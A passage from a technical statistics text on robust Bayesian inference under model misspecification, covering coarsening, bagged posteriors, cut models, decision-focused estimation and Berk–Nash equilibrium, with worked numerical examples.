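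For a coin, let x̄ be the share of heads in the n observed flips, X̄ the share in the idealised sample, and v = θ(1 − θ) the variance of one flip. The probability that R exceeds D is e^(−αD), so

$$\Pr(D<R\mid\theta)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-\alpha D}\mid\theta\bigr]\approx\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-\alpha(\bar x-\bar X)^2/2v}\mid\theta\right]\ \propto\ \exp\left\{-\frac{(\bar x-\theta)^2}{2v\,(1/\alpha+1/n)}\right\}$$

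The first approximation holds when the two shares are close. The last step uses the central limit theorem, which says that X̄ is roughly normal around θ with variance v/n. Averaging one normal curve over another adds their variances, here v/α and v/n.

The ordinary likelihood has the same shape, with 1/n in place of 1/α + 1/n. Coarsening therefore replaces n by αn/(α + n), which amounts to raising the likelihood to the power α/(α + n). The same argument works for any finite number of outcomes. For continuous data, Miller and Dunson show that the approximation is good when n is much smaller or much larger than α, and the formula interpolates between these two cases.

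Jewson lists coarsening among the tempered posteriors, but coarsening keeps the effective sample size below α, whereas with a fixed η it is ηn and grows without limit. With α = 1,000, a thousand observations count as 500 and a hundred thousand count as 990. Because of this limit, the posterior stops narrowing as more data arrive.

With α = 10, the coin analyst's odds on 45% over 90% approach 14 to 1 as the flips accumulate, the same odds ordinary Bayes gave after six heads and four tails. The analyst stays about 93% sure of the 45% hypothesis instead of becoming nearly certain. This is a smaller error, but the posterior still favours the same wrong hypothesis.

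### Testing whether a coin is fair

Miller and Dunson's example is a laboratory experiment with yes-or-no outcomes. One hypothesis is that the chance of success is exactly 50%, and the other allows any chance, with a uniform prior. Each has prior probability ½. Suppose the true chance is 50%, but small errors in running the experiment push the recorded rate to 51%.

With 1,000 outcomes, 51% of them successes, the ordinary posterior gives the 50% hypothesis a probability of 95%. With 100,000 outcomes and the same success rate, the probability falls to about one in two million. It falls because the ordinary posterior is computed as if the effect of the recording errors were part of the phenomenon.

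To tolerate a shift of about ε in the success rate, the analyst sets the mean of R to the divergence that shift produces, which is 2ε² near 50%. For ε = 0.02, this gives α = 1,250. After 100,000 outcomes, the coarsened posterior then gives the 50% hypothesis a probability of 96%. It can still reject that hypothesis when the discrepancy is large. At a recorded rate of 56%, the probability drops to 0.4%.

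Miller and Dunson consider it better to model the recording errors directly when the process that produces them is known and simple, but a simple error model may not correct the misspecification. For example, adding normal measurement error to a mixture of normal distributions gives another such mixture with larger variances, which is just as likely to have the wrong shape.

### Choosing α

Miller and Dunson suggest several ways to set α:

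- **From prior knowledge**, by translating an expected distortion into a divergence, as above. A rule of thumb is to set α = N to tolerate any distortion that would take at least N observations to detect.
- **From a calibration curve**, which plots fit against complexity as α increases. If the fit improves quickly at first and then levels off while complexity keeps rising, the analyst chooses α at the bend. For a million outcomes at a rate of 51%, the bend is near α = 2,500, and values from about 1,200 to 4,000 give similar results.
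- **By comparing the data with simulations** from a fitted model, if the divergence is easy to estimate.
- **By trying a range of values** and reporting how much the answer changes.

The analyst has to know roughly how large the bias is. For a proportion, if the expected shift is ε, the 95% interval extends at least about 1.4ε on either side, however large the sample. An analyst of the Facebook vaccine survey who expected a bias of 3 percentage points would have reported 70% plus or minus 4 points. The interval would have included the official figure of 53% only if the analyst had expected a bias of at least 12 points. A calibration curve wouldn't have helped, because a single proportion fits the survey's responses well.

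### Clustering blood cells

The best evidence for coarsening comes from *flow cytometry*, which measures several properties of thousands of individual cells in a blood sample. Biologists want to sort the cells into populations, and a common model treats each population as a multivariate normal distribution. The real populations have irregular shapes, so given enough cells, the ordinary posterior fits each one with several normal distributions and produces too many clusters.

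Miller and Dunson used 12 datasets from patients who had received blood or marrow transplants. Experts had already sorted the cells in each dataset by hand. Miller and Dunson chose α = 200 on the first six datasets and tested it on the other six. The score below measures agreement with the experts, and 1 means identical groupings.

| Dataset | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
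| Ordinary posterior | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Coarsened posterior | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The experts sorted the 23,377 cells in dataset 10 into three populations. The ordinary posterior typically found 13 clusters that each held more than 2% of the cells. With α = 200, the coarsened posterior gives the data the weight of 198 cells.

This helps because Bayes' rule penalises each extra parameter by about ½ ln n nats, while any improvement in fit is multiplied by n. Suppose an extra cluster has three parameters and improves the fit by 0.005 nats per cell. The ordinary posterior starts to favour it at roughly 2,300 cells. With α = 200, the total improvement can never exceed 1 nat, against a penalty of about 8 nats.

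These are large gains on real data, and Miller and Dunson report that the results match those of the best algorithms designed for flow cytometry. But they chose α using six datasets with expert labels, which most analysts don't have, and the chosen α did not suit every patient. On dataset 7, raising α to 500 would have increased the score from 0.67 to 0.94. They also used a fast variant of the tempered posterior, which gives similar but not identical results.

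### When coarsening goes wrong

Too small an α makes the posterior too wide and biases it towards simple models. An earlier version of the paper, Miller and Dunson's *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (2015), illustrates the first problem with a regression whose true relationship was slightly curved. With 10,000 observations, the ordinary 95% intervals were far from the true values for three of the six coefficients. All six coarsened intervals contained the true values, but at least one was much wider than necessary, even though α was chosen using knowledge of the truth.

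Coarsening also lacks the coherence that Bissiri and colleagues require. With α = 1,000, two batches of 1,000 observations count as 667 observations if the analyst coarsens them together, but as 500 each, or 1,000 in total, if the analyst coarsens them separately. After a hundred batches coarsened separately, the total is 50,000, so it is no longer capped at α. An analyst who coarsens a stream of data therefore has to recompute the power from the full sample size each time new data arrive.

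### Averaging posteriors over resampled datasets

Two analysts who fit the same wrong model to different datasets from the same source can reach contradictory conclusions. In *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors*, Huggins and Miller (2023) simulated six datasets of 100 readings with variance 25 and fitted a normal model with variance 1. Five of the six 95% intervals missed the true mean, and many pairs of posteriors barely overlapped.

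They turn this into a test that doesn't depend on which parameter value one regards as the target. If a method's 95% intervals are valid, intervals from two independent datasets both contain the target with probability at least 0.95², so they must overlap at least 90% of the time. In this example the ordinary intervals overlap only 42% of the time. Passing the test doesn't show that a method's intervals are valid, since a method that always reported the same interval would pass.

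Their remedy is *bagging*, short for bootstrap aggregating:

1. Draw M observations from the data at random, with replacement.
2. Compute the ordinary posterior from this resampled dataset.
3. Repeat this 50 to 100 times and average the posteriors.

The justification for bagged posteriors resembles Richard Jeffrey's rule for updating on uncertain evidence. If an analyst knew the true distribution of datasets, it would be natural to average the posterior over the datasets that might have occurred. Bagging approximates that distribution by resampling the observed data.

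Huggins and Miller (2019), in *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors*, derive the spread of the result. The variance of an average of distributions is their average variance plus the variance of their centres. In large samples this gives

$$\text{covariance of the bagged posterior}\ \approx\ \frac1M\left(H^{-1}+H^{-1}VH^{-1}\right)$$

The first term is the spread of a single posterior, and the second is the sandwich covariance. So if M = n and the observations are independent, the bagged posterior is never too narrow in large samples.

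When the model is right, the two terms are equal, so M = n doubles the variance. The 95% interval is then 41% wider than necessary and covers the target 99.4% of the time. Setting M = 2n would remove this excess, but an analyst who knew the model was right wouldn't need bagging.

In general, the best M for a single parameter is n(1 + r), where r is the ratio of the model's variance to the sandwich variance. In the normal example with assumed variance 1, true variance 4 and 100 readings, M = 100 gives 97% coverage and M = 125 gives 95%. The analyst can estimate the best M by first running with M = n and then computing n·v*/(v* − v), where v is the ordinary posterior variance and v* is the bagged one. With several parameters, a single M can't suit them all, and Huggins and Miller recommend the smallest of the estimates.

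Most newer research is about reducing the computation needed for so many posteriors. *Variational bagging* uses fast approximate posteriors and also tunes M to come close to the sandwich covariance. *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (2026) applies bagging to martingale posteriors, which have no explicit prior. A martingale posterior simulates future observations from a predictive model and computes the quantity of interest from the completed dataset. Its spread is unreliable if the predictive model is even mildly wrong. Bagging corrects the spread without extra computation, so the method is practical for high-dimensional problems.

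### Two wrong models that fit equally well

Bagging has its most striking effect when two models fit equally well. If a coin is fair but the only hypotheses are 25% and 75% heads, the ordinary posterior becomes nearly certain of one or the other, with equal chances. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, prove that when each bootstrap dataset is as large as the original (M = n), the bagged probability of either model converges to a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

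The coin shows why. Let S be the surplus of heads over tails in n flips. When n is large, nearly every resampled dataset makes the posterior almost certain of one hypothesis, and 75% wins whenever the resampled surplus is positive. That surplus is roughly normal with mean SM/n and standard deviation √M. The bagged probability of the 75% hypothesis is therefore about

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac Mn}\cdot\frac{S}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

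where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a fair coin S/√n is itself standard normal, so with M = n the result is uniform. If M grows more slowly than n, but faster than √n, the result tends to ½.

Suppose 5,050 of 10,000 coin flips land heads, and the model allows only two values for the chance of heads, 75% and 25%. The ordinary posterior favours the 75% hypothesis by about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 1. The bagged posterior gives that hypothesis a probability of 84% when each bootstrap dataset has M = 10,000 flips, and 62% when M = 1,000.

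Bagging also makes serious mistakes rarer when one model is slightly better. If the better model's expected lead is twice the lead's standard deviation, the ordinary posterior becomes nearly certain of the worse model in about one dataset in 50. The bagged posterior, with M = n, gives the worse model more than 90% probability in only about 7 datasets in 100,000.

For choosing between models, Huggins and Miller suggest M = n^0.95 by default and M = n^0.75 when the models are clearly wrong and data are plentiful. For estimating parameters when the ordinary posterior is too narrow, they recommend an M between n and 2n. An analyst who wants to do both may therefore have to run the procedure twice.

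Huggins and Miller tested the method on the family tree of 13 whale species and the hippopotamus, using five models of how DNA or proteins evolve. The simplest model's ordinary posterior had almost no overlap with the others, so the choice of model decided the tree. With bagging, every pair of posteriors overlapped, typically by 30% to 50% of the probability. Very vague posteriors would overlap too, so they also checked which trees received the probability. For all but the protein model, the bagged posteriors gave substantial weight to the two trees that the most flexible DNA model favoured. This is good evidence of stability, though nobody knows the true tree for certain.

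Bagging can make a posterior more stable without making it more accurate. For the coin analyst with 60 heads in 100 flips, the bagged posterior still assigns about 99% probability to the 45% hypothesis, because few resampled datasets contain the 71 or more heads that would make the 90% hypothesis competitive.

### The spread across resamples as a diagnostic

The two terms in the bagged covariance are equal under a correct model, so comparing them checks the model. With M = n, Huggins and Miller's *mismatch index* is 1 − 2v/v*. A value near zero indicates no problem, a positive value means the ordinary posterior is too narrow, and a negative value means it is too wide. In the normal example with assumed variance 1, the index is 0.6 if the true variance is 4 and −0.6 if it is 0.25. The index is undefined if v* is smaller than v, which can result from severe misspecification or too little data.

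For linear regressions on real data, the index was 1.00 for California house prices, 0.62 for Boston house prices and 0.03 for a diabetes dataset.

Like any comparison of H with V, the index cannot detect errors that leave the two equal, such as sampling bias. Resampling the Facebook survey's respondents would widen the interval around 70% from ±0.18 to ±0.25 percentage points, the same widening expected for a correct model.

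Bagging also works poorly on correlated data, because drawing observations one at a time destroys their order. For the sticky coin, bagging with M = n raises the coverage of the 95% interval from 49% to only 64%, and the index is again zero. Resampling blocks of consecutive flips would preserve most of the correlation, but Huggins and Miller leave the theory for such data to future research.

### Cutting the feedback from a suspect module

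Analysts often know that one part of a model is worse than another, but neither coarsening nor bagging uses this knowledge. *Modularization in Bayesian analysis, with emphasis on analysis of computer models* (Liu, Bayarri and Berger, 2009) considers models built from parts, or modules, and argues that analysts should sometimes prevent a poor module from influencing a good one.

Suppose a careful random sample of 1,000 adults gives a vaccine uptake of 53%, while the Facebook survey of 250,000 gives 70%. The analyst models the Facebook result as the true share φ plus a bias b, and gives b a normal prior with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. That prior is far too narrow, since the actual bias is about 17 points.

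The random sample has a standard error of 1.6 points. As a measurement of φ, the survey has a standard error of about 1 point, nearly all of it from the prior on b. Full Bayesian updating weights each source by its precision and gives φ a posterior mean of 65.1%, with a 95% interval of ±1.7 points. The confident prior on b has moved a good estimate 12 points in the wrong direction.

A *cut model* estimates φ from the random sample alone and then uses the survey to estimate b. Writing z for the sample and w for the survey, the two distributions are

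$$\begin{aligned}\text{full:}\quad&\pi(\varphi\mid z,w)\,\pi(b\mid\varphi,w)\\ \text{cut:}\quad&\pi(\varphi\mid z)\,\pi(b\mid\varphi,w)\end{aligned}$$

The full posterior of φ is proportional to π(φ | z) p(w | φ), where p(w | φ) averages the survey's likelihood over the prior on b. The cut removes p(w | φ), so the survey no longer affects φ, but uncertainty about φ still carries over to b. The cut model estimates φ at 53%, plus or minus 3.1 points, and the bias at about 17 points.

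Here a better prior would also work. If the prior on b had a standard deviation of 10 points, full updating would give 53.4%. A random sample of 100,000 would also outweigh the bad prior. Cutting is most useful when the suspect module has no parameter that could account for its error. For example, an analyst who assumed no bias would pool the two sources and get 69.9%, and collecting more of both in the same proportions wouldn't change the estimate.

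*Cuts in Bayesian graphical models* (Plummer, 2015) gives a real example. Surveys measure how common human papillomavirus (HPV) is in 13 populations, and a regression relates these rates to cervical cancer. The regression fits poorly, so full updating shifts the estimated infection rates to bring the points closer to the curve. Researchers may reasonably object to using a doubtful regression to revise a direct measurement.

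The cut also has drawbacks. If the Facebook survey had been as accurate as the analyst believed, full updating would have given a standard error of 0.85 points instead of 1.6. If the random sample were the biased source, the cut would stop the Facebook survey from correcting it.

### Why naive sampling fails

Most Bayesian software samples from a posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, updating one unknown at a time. The obvious way to implement a cut is to alternate between drawing φ using only z and updating b with a step that would leave π(b | φ, w) unchanged if φ stayed fixed.

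Plummer shows that the algorithms of this kind in the OpenBUGS program do not in general converge to the cut distribution. A typical update moves b only part of the way toward its conditional distribution given φ, and φ then changes again. This lag is harmless in ordinary samplers because every step preserves the same joint distribution. The naive first step doesn't preserve the cut distribution, because it ignores the current value of b. A valid step that accounts for b requires p(w | φ), which is usually a difficult integral.

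In the vaccine example, the correct standard deviation for b is 1.57 points. Suppose each update uses a fresh draw of φ and moves b a tenth of the way towards its new average, adding just enough noise to make the update valid for a fixed φ. The sampler settles on a standard deviation of 0.37 points, or 0.91 if b moves halfway each time. The result depends on how far b is set to move at each update, and running the sampler longer doesn't correct it.

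The straightforward solution is to draw many values of φ from π(φ | z), run a separate sampler for b at each one until it converges, and keep the last value of b. This is slow but easy to run in parallel. Plummer uses it as a standard of comparison and also proposes a faster approximation that breaks each change in φ into small steps.

### Between cutting and full updating

A slightly biased survey still contains useful information. *Semi-Modular Inference* (Carmona and Nicholls, 2020) raises only the suspect module's likelihood to a power η while estimating φ, then estimates b given φ with the full likelihood. Setting η = 0 gives the cut model and η = 1 gives full updating.

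Suppose that the Facebook survey's bias were 2 points instead of 17. Over repeated samples, the root-mean-square error of the estimated share would be

- 1.58 points with the cut model
- 1.50 points with full updating
- 1.24 points with η = 0.003.

The best η is small because the survey is large. At η = 0.5 its responses still count as 125,000, and the result is almost the same as with full updating. An analyst who tried only evenly spaced values between 0 and 1 could easily miss the useful range. With a bias of 17 points, the best choice would be very close to a complete cut.

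The bias is unknown in practice, so the analyst must choose η from the data. *Better together? Statistical learning in models made of modules* (Jacob, Murray, Holmes and Robert, 2017) compares full, cut and other distributions by how well they predict, and Carmona and Nicholls choose η in a similar way. In the original example, a forecast of 65% has a log loss about 0.03 nats higher per new random response than a forecast of 53%, so a few hundred extra responses would expose the problem. The choice of data to predict matters, because a biased estimate of φ could predict new responses to the Facebook survey just as well, with b compensating for the error.

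### What each method requires

| Method | What the user must know | What it repairs | Does it move the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | The rough size of the distortion, or examples on which to tune α | Growing certainty and needless complexity in large samples | Not for parameters within a given model, but it can favour a simpler model |
| Bagging | That observations, or blocks of them, are independent enough to resample | Intervals that are too narrow, and arbitrary choices between similar models | No |
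| Cut model | Which module to trust | Errors that spread from a suspect module to a trusted one | Yes, to where the trusted data alone would put it |
| Semi-modular inference | Which module to trust, and data for choosing η | The same errors, while keeping some of the suspect module's information | Usually, by an amount that depends on η |

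## Choosing actions from the closest model

The methods described so far improve estimates or make margins of error more accurate. But people often fit a model to decide how to act, and the hypothesis that predicts best can lead to the worst decision.

### An even-money bet

Suppose someone offers the coin analyst an even-money bet on every flip. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the posterior puts almost all its probability on the 45% hypothesis, so the analyst bets on tails and expects to gain 0.10 per unit staked. The bet loses 0.20 per unit on average. Under the 90% hypothesis, which now has almost no posterior probability, the analyst would have bet on heads and gained an average of 0.20 per unit. The analyst would have expected to gain 0.80, but with a fixed stake this overestimate wouldn't change the result, which depends only on the side chosen.

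More flips make the analyst surer of tails, and tempering or bagging the posterior doesn't change the bet.

Log loss prefers the 45% hypothesis because it rewards good advice on many different bets. Consider a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads. A bettor who thinks the chance of heads is q buys the ticket at any price c below q. If the true chance is p, this policy goes wrong only at prices between q and p, where the mistake costs |p − c|. The KL divergence adds up these costs over all prices, with extra weight on prices near 0 and 1:

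$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\int_q^p\frac{p-c}{c\,(1-c)}\,dc$$

Acting on the 45% hypothesis leads to the wrong choice at prices from 0.45 to 0.60, and acting on the 90% hypothesis does so at prices from 0.60 to 0.90. Over the whole range, the 45% hypothesis does much better. But an even-money bet has a price of 0.50, where only the 90% hypothesis leads to the right choice.

### A limit on the regret

When payoffs are bounded, a small divergence limits the damage. Let p be the true distribution of outcomes and q the model's. Write u(a) for the payoff of action a, which depends on the outcome, and B for the gap between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. The best action under p is a_p, and the model recommends a_q. The *regret* of following the model is the expected payoff it gives up:

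$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_p[u(a_p)]-\mathbb{E}_p[u(a_q)]=\ &\bigl(\mathbb{E}_p[u(a_p)]-\mathbb{E}_q[u(a_p)]\bigr)+\bigl(\mathbb{E}_q[u(a_p)]-\mathbb{E}_q[u(a_q)]\bigr)\\&+\bigl(\mathbb{E}_q[u(a_q)]-\mathbb{E}_p[u(a_q)]\bigr)\end{aligned}$$

The middle bracket can't be positive, because a_q is the best action under q. Each of the other two compares the average of one payoff under p and under q, and these averages differ by at most B times the total variation distance, the largest gap in any event's probability. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. So

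$$\text{regret}\ \le\ 2B\cdot \mathrm{TV}(p,q)\ \le\ 2B\sqrt{\tfrac12 D(p\,\|\,q)}$$

For the coin, payoffs run from −1 to 1 and the total variation distance is 0.15, so both limits on regret are about 0.60. The actual regret is 0.40, the difference between gaining 0.20 and losing 0.20. For a hypothesis just below 50%, the distance is about 0.10 and the regret of 0.40 reaches the limit. The 90% hypothesis has a limit of 1.20 but no regret, so the limits don't show which hypothesis leads to better choices.

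Regret can never exceed B, so the KL version of the guarantee adds nothing once the divergence reaches half a nat. The closest Poisson model for the insurer is 1.00 nats from the truth, and more data won't bring it closer. Divergences also add up over independent outcomes, so if a payoff depends on a whole sequence of 12 flips, the 45% hypothesis is 0.54 nats from the truth.

Even a tiny divergence can be costly when the payoff range is large. Suppose a business has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £1,000,000, but uses a model in which the chance is 1 in 10,000. The expected loss under the model is £100, so the business turns down full insurance at £500. The true expected loss is £1,000, so the regret is £500. The divergence is only 0.0014 nats, but the total variation limit on regret is £1,800 and the KL limit is about £53,000. Regret has no limit if payoffs are unbounded.

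### Decisions that the closest model gets right

A large divergence does no harm if the decision depends only on something the closest model gets right. The insurer's Poisson model matches the true average number of claims. If the payoff of every action is a constant plus a multiple of the number of claims, the model gives the correct expected payoff for every action, so the regret is zero even though the divergence is 1.00 nats.

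In linear regression with normal noise, the closest model has the smallest squared error in its class. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* derives a second useful property from the expected log loss of a regression with noise variance σ²:

$$\frac{\text{expected squared error}}{2\sigma^2}+\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

Minimising over σ² gives a variance equal to the expected squared error, so the closest model's variance correctly measures how large its errors are on average.

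A model's error at a particular input can be much larger than its average error. For the curve y = x² with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the closest line has a noise standard deviation of 0.075, which equals its root-mean-square error. At either end of the range, the line is off by 0.17, so someone who has to act at x = 1 shouldn't rely on the model's stated accuracy.

Log loss is also the right criterion for a gambler who sizes each bet to maximize the long-run growth of wealth. At even money, a gambler who believes the chance of heads is q should stake a fraction |2q − 1| of current wealth on the likelier side. The average growth in log wealth per flip is then ln 2 minus the log loss. With the 45% hypothesis, the gambler stakes 10% on tails and typically has 8% of the original wealth left after 100 flips. With the 90% hypothesis, which leads to better bets when the stakes are fixed,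 the gambler stakes 80% on heads and typically has less than a trillionth left.

### Optimising beyond the data

In the examples so far, the decision doesn't affect how the outcomes arise. A missing variable can do much more damage when it does.

Suppose a translation agency's clients value a day's work at x₁ − 2x₂, where x₁ is the number of pages and x₂ the number of serious errors. The agency records the pages and the clients' valuations but not the errors. Its translators work at a comfortable speed and average 0.3 errors per page, so a day's work is worth x₁ − 2(0.3x₁) = 0.4x₁ on average. A regression of value on pages gives a coefficient of 0.4.

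If the valuations scatter normally around 0.4x₁ with a constant standard deviation, say 0.5, the regression gives exactly the right distribution of value for each page count in these data. Its KL divergence is zero, and it passes every check on held-out days. It is also a good guide to choices that resemble the data. For example, the agency should prefer a translator who comfortably does five pages a day to one who comfortably does three.

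Now the agency uses the model to set targets, and pushes a translator from four pages a day to ten. The rush leads to eight errors. The model predicts a value of 4, but the true value is −6. If errors rise steadily with the pace, the intermediate targets look like this:

| Pages | Errors | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 2.4 | −0.9 |
| 8 | 5.7 | 3.2 | −3.5 |
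| 10 | 8.0 | 4.0 | −6.0 |

In the data, page counts varied because some translators are better than others. The agency instead raised the count by hurrying people, so the usual relation between pages and errors no longer held. A stronger optimiser does more harm here because it goes further towards the actions that score highest under the model.

More data of the same kind only makes the agency more confident. If the recorded days are spread evenly between two and six pages, 100 of them give a 95% interval of 4 ± 0.24 for the average value of a ten-page day. With 10,000 days, the interval is 4 ± 0.024.

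The regret bound still holds, but the divergence in it must be measured under the conditions that the action creates. This divergence is zero on ordinary days but 200 nats on the rushed ten-page day, if valuations vary as much as usual. The agency can't learn this from its records.

### Fitting the model to the decision

An analyst who knows the loss each decision would have caused on past data can fit the model to minimize that loss instead of log loss.

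Suppose a fishmonger has to decide how many kilograms to buy each morning. Every kilogram left over costs 1 and every kilogram short costs 9, so the best order is the 90th percentile of demand. Demand is spread evenly between 0 and 20 kilograms, but the fishmonger models it as an exponential distribution with an unknown mean. The closest exponential has the correct mean, 10, but its 90th percentile is 23 kilograms, which is more than customers ever want. The best order is 18 kilograms. To get that order from the model, the fishmonger has to set its mean to 7.8, even though the true mean is 10.

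Researchers in data-driven optimisation call the two methods *estimate-then-optimize*, which fits by maximum likelihood and then picks the best decision under the fitted model, and *integrated estimation-optimization*. The integrated method chooses the parameter whose recommended decision would have been cheapest on the past data. With 100 days of data, large-sample formulas give these average regrets per day:

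| True demand | Fit by likelihood | Fit by decision cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 10 (model right) | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Even between 0 and 20 (model wrong) | 4.0 | 0.09 |

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, prove that this reversal holds generally for smooth problems. If the model is right, the regret of both methods shrinks like 1/n, but in large samples the likelihood method has at least as high a probability of keeping its regret below any given level. This is because regret near the best decision is roughly a squared estimation error, and no standard estimator has a smaller large-sample variance than maximum likelihood. If the model is wrong, some regret may remain no matter how much data there is, and the integrated method leaves no more of it than the likelihood method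 does. Their experiments on stock ordering and investment portfolios agreed with the theory in large samples.

They also consider a third method, which ignores the model and picks the decision with the lowest average cost on past data. It performs worst of the three when the model is right and best when the model is wrong. For the fishmonger, who sets a single quantity, it matches the integrated method because both choose the 90th percentile of past demand. A model becomes useful when the order should depend on something else, such as the weather. If no two days have the same weather, a method that can choose any order for any weather will fit each past day separately and give no guidance for the next one.

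Taken literally, the 2023 result means that the slightest misspecification reverses the ranking. Every model is slightly wrong in practice, so we need to know how wrong a model must be before the ranking reverses. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) address this with finite-sample bounds in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*. They find that under a wrong model, the integrated method's permanent regret is no larger than the likelihood method's. The integrated method's regret also varies around its permanent level only by order 1/n, whereas the likelihood method's can vary by order 1/√n. For the fishmonger with 100 days of data, the likelihood method's regret of 4.0 has a standard deviation of about 1.3. But if the model is nearly right, the likelihood method can make very large regrets rarer, because its estimates vary less.

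In a rough calculation for the fishmonger, fitting by likelihood lowers the regret by about 18/n when the model is right. If a slightly wrong model had a permanent regret of 0.05 under likelihood fitting and none under the integrated method, likelihood fitting would still have lower regret for about the first year of daily data. This supports fitting to the decision when checks show a clear failure that affects the decision, and using likelihood when data are scarce and the model fits well.

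A model fitted to one decision may work poorly for another. Suppose the cost of a shortage falls to 1 per kilogram, so that the best order is the median, 10 kilograms. The closest exponential gives an order of 6.9 kilograms, with a regret of 0.47, and the one with a mean of 7.8 gives 5.4 kilograms, with a regret of 1.05. Grünwald and van Ommen see severe limits to what one posterior can do for several unrelated tasks. For example, they don't know how to build a posterior that concentrates on both the best predictor for squared error and the best for absolute error, since the two may differ. A clinic that needs the mean wait for staffing and the median wait for patients may have to run two analyses.

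Decision costs can also be hard to minimise. The coin analyst bets on tails whenever the forecast is below 50%, so changing it from 45% to 46% doesn't change the cost, which gives a fitting algorithm no information about which way to move. Elmachtoub and Grigas met the same difficulty with the decision loss they proposed for problems with linear costs, and replaced that loss with a convex substitute.

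*Loss-calibrated inference* sounds similar but addresses a different problem, that some posteriors are too complicated to compute exactly. It looks for an approximation that leads to actions with low expected loss under the exact posterior. For the coin, tails is the better choice under the exact posterior, so a loss-calibrated approximation would lead to tails too.

Fitting to the decision would not have helped the translation agency. The method requires the loss that each candidate decision would have produced on the past data, and the agency can't work out what a rushed ten-page day would have been worth. The fishmonger can calculate the loss for an order of 18 kilograms without ever having placed one, because demand doesn't depend on the order.

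### Stress-testing a decision

Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, keep the fitted model and test how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. Let π be the fitted distribution of whatever determines the loss. For each action, they find the highest expected loss under any distribution within a KL divergence C of π. The worst case has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{worst}}(\theta)\ \propto\ \pi(\theta)\,e^{\lambda L(\theta)}$$

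Here L is the loss of the action, and λ grows with C. The derivation is the same as for the generalized posterior, but with the sign of the loss reversed. An analyst with random draws from π only needs to reweight them by e^(λL) and average the losses again.

For the coin, let π be the forecast for the next flip, 45% heads. A forecast of 50% heads is only 0.005 nats away from π, and it reduces the expected gain from betting on tails to zero. An analyst who allows for errors larger than that should refuse the bet. Refusing avoids an expected loss of 0.20 per unit, but the method can't find the profitable bet on heads. If C is 0.045, just enough to include the truth, the worst-case expected loss per unit is 0.20 for a bet on tails and 0.39 for a bet on heads.

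Watson and Holmes apply the method to a fictitious choice between a vaccination programme and the status quo, using a model with 28 parameters. The status quo had a slightly lower expected loss, but its loss was more variable, and a very small C reversed the preference. When they perturbed the model at random instead of in the worst direction, the status quo was still more likely to be the better choice. Worst-case tests penalise actions with variable losses, so a reversal at small C may reflect that variability more than any fault in the model.

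Their second example compares schedules for breast cancer screening. Tiny perturbations changed which of the six leading schedules was best, but the six had nearly equal expected losses, so choosing the wrong one would increase the expected loss only slightly. Reporting the possible regret is therefore more informative than reporting only whether the best action changes.

Choosing C is hard, and Watson and Holmes call it an open problem. In *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, Robert and Rousseau (2016) point out that when the dataset is large and the posterior very concentrated, a fixed C allows only tiny changes to the posterior and gives a "fake impression of robustness". In the Facebook vaccine survey, moving the posterior from 70% to the official 53% would take a C of about 17,000 nats.

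The choice of which distribution to perturb therefore matters. If the coin analyst perturbs the posterior over the two hypotheses instead of the forecast for the next flip, reaching 50% heads takes 2.6 nats after 100 flips and 29 nats after 1,000. Watson and Holmes recommend perturbing only the quantities that enter the loss. This helps when the loss depends on a future outcome, which stays uncertain however much data there is, but not when it depends on a parameter such as the vaccination rate.

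Robert and Rousseau also doubt that the method works well when there are more than a few actions to choose from. Each action has its own worst-case distribution, which makes sense for evaluating a given action but is harder to interpret when the analyst is searching a continuous range of actions for the best one.

The translation agency faces that kind of search, and the stress test would not have changed its target. The model predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5 for the value of any day's work, so a given C lowers the worst-case average by 0.5√(2C), regardless of the number of pages. With C = 2, every prediction falls by 1, and ten pages still looks best. For the test to catch the error, C would have to grow as the target moves away from the recorded days, and the agency can't tell from its data how fast it should grow.

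## Agents whose actions produce their own data

The translation agency learned from old records and then acted once. A firm that sets a price every day keeps learning, and its prices determine what it learns about. If the firm's model is wrong, its prices also affect which hypothesis is closest to the truth, just as the choice of inputs affects which straight line is closest to a curve.

### A monopolist who never settles on a price

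Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, shows that such an agent can keep switching between actions forever. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a version with simple numbers.

A firm with no costs can charge a price p of 2 or 10. Its average sales are 42 − 4p, so on average it sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, for revenues of 68 and 20. The firm knows that demand is linear in price with normal noise of variance 1, but it considers only intercepts from 33 to 40 and slopes from 3 to 3.5.

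If the firm charges 2 for a long time, its sales average 34, and the only line in its model that fits this average is 40 − 3p. That line predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100 instead of the current 68, so the firm raises its price.

If it then charged 10 for long enough, it would see average sales of 2. The lines that fit this have slopes between 3.1 and 3.5, and all predict revenue of at least 53 at the low price, against 20 at the high one. The firm would go back to charging 2, and the process would start again.

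### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo define an equilibrium for agents like this. Let w(a) be the share of periods in which the agent takes action a. The closest models are those that minimise the average KL divergence over the actions it takes:

$$K(\theta,w)=\sum_a w(a)\,D\bigl(p^*(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\bigr)$$

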